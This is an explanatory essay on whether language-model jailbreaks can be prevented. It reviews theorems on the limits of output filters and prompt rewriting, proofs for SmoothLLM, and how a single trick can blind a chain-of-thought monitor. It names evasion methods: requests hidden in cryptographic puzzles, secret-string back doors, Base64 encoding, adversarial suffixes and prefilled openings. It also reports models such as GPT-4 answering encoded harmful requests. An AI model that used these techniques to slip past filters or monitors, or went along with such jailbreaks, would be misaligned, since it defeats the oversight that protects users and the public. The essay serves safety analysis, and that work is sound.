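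An output filter might catch a harmful answer even if the prompt looked innocent. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about the limits of these filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But the theorem applies only where judging the harm is itself very hard. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Plain instructions for making a weapon, which a novice would need, are much easier to recognise as harmful. The model could disguise its answer for the user to decode, but this again requires a model that cooperates with the attacker.

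Another defence rewrites each prompt before the model sees it, which could scramble the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues show that this can fail too. They connect the problem to watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's text, and show that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can too.

### Do results of 2026 undermine the assumptions?

Anyone who can factor *n* into *p* and *q* can use the creator's shortcut, so a fast way to factor large numbers would break the standard puzzle. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the weakened algorithms, so it is unclear whether the puzzle is affected.

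Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from learning with errors, the problem of recovering hidden numbers from equations with small random errors. It is closely related to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reviewed a different set of results from Anthropic. These included a quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, but no better way for an ordinary computer to attack mainstream systems. Other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, on which the plain form of learning with errors relies. The November results therefore don't obviously help a filter on an ordinary computer solve these puzzles.

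*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) concludes from the evidence so far that the mathematical foundations of digital security are not crumbling. Goldwasser helped write the filter theorem and has a commercial interest in cryptography as co-founder of an encryption company, but the CIRG review supports this conclusion for lattices.

If every time-lock puzzle were broken, the proof of the main theorem would fail, but filters might still miss some harmful prompts. One variant needs no unproved assumption. If the attacker and the model share a secret random string as long as the message, they can use it to hide a single request from any filter, however powerful. This setup is closer to a planted back door than to an ordinary jailbreak.

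### What other proofs rule out

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) uses computability theory to argue that a perfect guard is impossible, because for some sets of texts, no program can correctly decide whether any given text belongs. The paper qualifies this argument for outputs of bounded length and for guards that only need a low average error. Real models produce replies of limited length, so a program could in principle contain a list of every forbidden reply. The list would be far too long to use in practice, but the fact that it could exist in principle shows that the obstacle in real systems is the amount of computation.

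*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that one setting of a model's parameters cannot exactly satisfy certain separate requirements for harmful and harmless inputs. The proof assumes that the functions involved are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. If two such functions agree on any small region, they agree everywhere connected to it, so the model cannot match one target exactly on harmful inputs and a different target exactly on harmless ones. But it can come extremely close to both, which would be good enough for a developer. For example, a steep logistic curve is real-analytic, yet it can stay within a billionth of 0 on one side and a billionth of 1 on the other, with only a narrow transition between them.

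*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) examines how much any training algorithm could achieve with a fixed base model and reward. This limit helps developers judge whether existing algorithms can be improved, but they can also change the base model, for instance by filtering its training data.

There are proofs in favour of defences too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives one for SmoothLLM, which makes *N* copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and goes by the majority of the model's replies. If each altered copy has a probability *a* of defeating the attack, the defence works with probability

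Σ C(*N*, *i*) *a*^*i* (1 − *a*)^(*N* − *i*)

where the sum runs from half of *N* upwards and C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* copies. With ten copies and *a* = 0.8, this is 99.4%. The guarantee assumes that the adversarial suffix stops working once a certain number of its characters change. That may hold for a string of gibberish, but a role play with a few spelling mistakes is still a role play.

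### Can robustness be good enough?

None of these proofs shows how hard it is to find a working jailbreak for a real model. A company could accept that jailbreaks will always exist and still hope to make them too hard for most attackers to find. Anthropic takes this position and thinks full robustness is probably impossible for any model. It expects many minor jailbreaks, which expose only behaviour that is very unlikely to be harmful, and some narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour. Its main concern is universal jailbreaks, which it hopes to find and fix before malicious users can exploit them.

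The best argument for this approach is that a developer can make attacks harder gradually, whereas full robustness would require blocking every working prompt. But making jailbreaks hard to find protects little once someone shares one. A novice might need only a minute to copy a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find, so the developer also has to detect and block it quickly.

FAR.AI emphasises how much companies could improve with what they already know. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence. The organisation concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Two companies' models withstood attacks that broke two others, which supports this conclusion for the attacks it tested but does not show that known methods can stop an attacker who adapts to the target. Cognitive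 Revolution reports that a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, though doing so takes weeks.

Gleave believed for most of a decade that adversarial robustness was unsolvable, but now thinks defenders have the advantage in one area, preventing models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over several turns. An attack on an image classifier only has to change one label, whereas a jailbroken language model has to understand the harmful goal and keep helping for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it. Gleave adds that even when a model is jailbroken, the harmful plan usually appears in its chain of thought, where a monitor can detect it.

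Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of detecting the problem in each of 50 passages. If the chances are independent, the attacker evades detection in all 50 only about 8% of the time (0.95^50). But if one trick stops the monitor from detecting the problem anywhere in the conversation, the later checks add nothing. Boundary Point Jailbreaking defeats a filter in this way, so developers cannot assume independence.

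The UK AI Security Institute expects safeguards to give governments and companies time to prepare for dangerous AI abilities. As algorithms and computing become more efficient, building a model with any given dangerous ability gets cheaper, and eventually someone will release one without good safeguards. Protecting the most capable models until then creates what the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". This argument holds even if every safeguard eventually fails, but the buffer may be too short. The institute estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, while Gleave notes that hospitals can take over a year to install security fixes.

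### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, because the harm an output causes depends on who uses it and for what. The best support for this view comes from cybersecurity, where the same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on whether the target's owner has agreed. Gleave similarly argues that writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is not very different from writing an ordinary operating system driver. No amount of robustness would help a model distinguish two identical requests, so the context has to come from elsewhere, such as customer checks or account monitoring.

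The argument is weaker where almost nobody has a legitimate need for the answer. A model that refuses to give detailed help with a biological weapon prevents harm in nearly every context. According to Cognitive Revolution, Gleave thinks biology has a relatively clear boundary between harmful and harmless requests, which is one reason companies defend better against its misuse. Chemical weapons are harder because international conventions already name the agents, and the sensitive information is how to manufacture them, which has many ordinary uses. So how much a model's own refusals can contribute to safety depends on the subject.

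### Do jailbreaks show that models lack stable values?

Some people read jailbreaks as evidence that safety training shapes behaviour without instilling stable values. Gleave holds the related view that a model's representations of values form in pretraining, and that later training mostly shifts the model among personas that pretraining already made possible. If a stable value is a disposition that holds wherever the reasons for it apply, many models' refusals do not reflect stable values. For example, GPT-4 refused requests in plain English but answered them when they were encoded in Base64, although the possible harm was the same.

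Some jailbreaks are better evidence than others that a model's disposition to refuse is unstable. A user who falsely claims to own a server misleads the model about the facts, and the same lie could mislead a well-meaning person. Deleting the refusal direction alters the network, so it shows that someone can remove the disposition but not that it was unstable before. Adversarial suffixes and prefilled openings are stronger evidence because they change neither the relevant facts nor the network. Zhao and colleagues found that, under some jailbreak prompts, models still represented a request as harmful while answering it, so recognising harm was evidently not enough to make them refuse.

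The best reply is that stability comes in degrees and training can increase it. The reasoning models that Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver used as attackers succeeded on most goals against DeepSeek-V3 but on hardly any against Claude 4 Sonnet. A weakness common to all safety training cannot explain that gap. But the test measured only behaviour, so it cannot show whether Claude 4 Sonnet had more stable values or had just learned to recognise more attacks.

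Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly from their theorems that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, so developers cannot make a capable model safe just by putting filters around it. They argue that a filter as capable as the model would not solve the problem, because someone would then have to align the filter. This argument is weaker than the theorems, because a filter only has to produce a score, so it never gives an attacker an answer to use.
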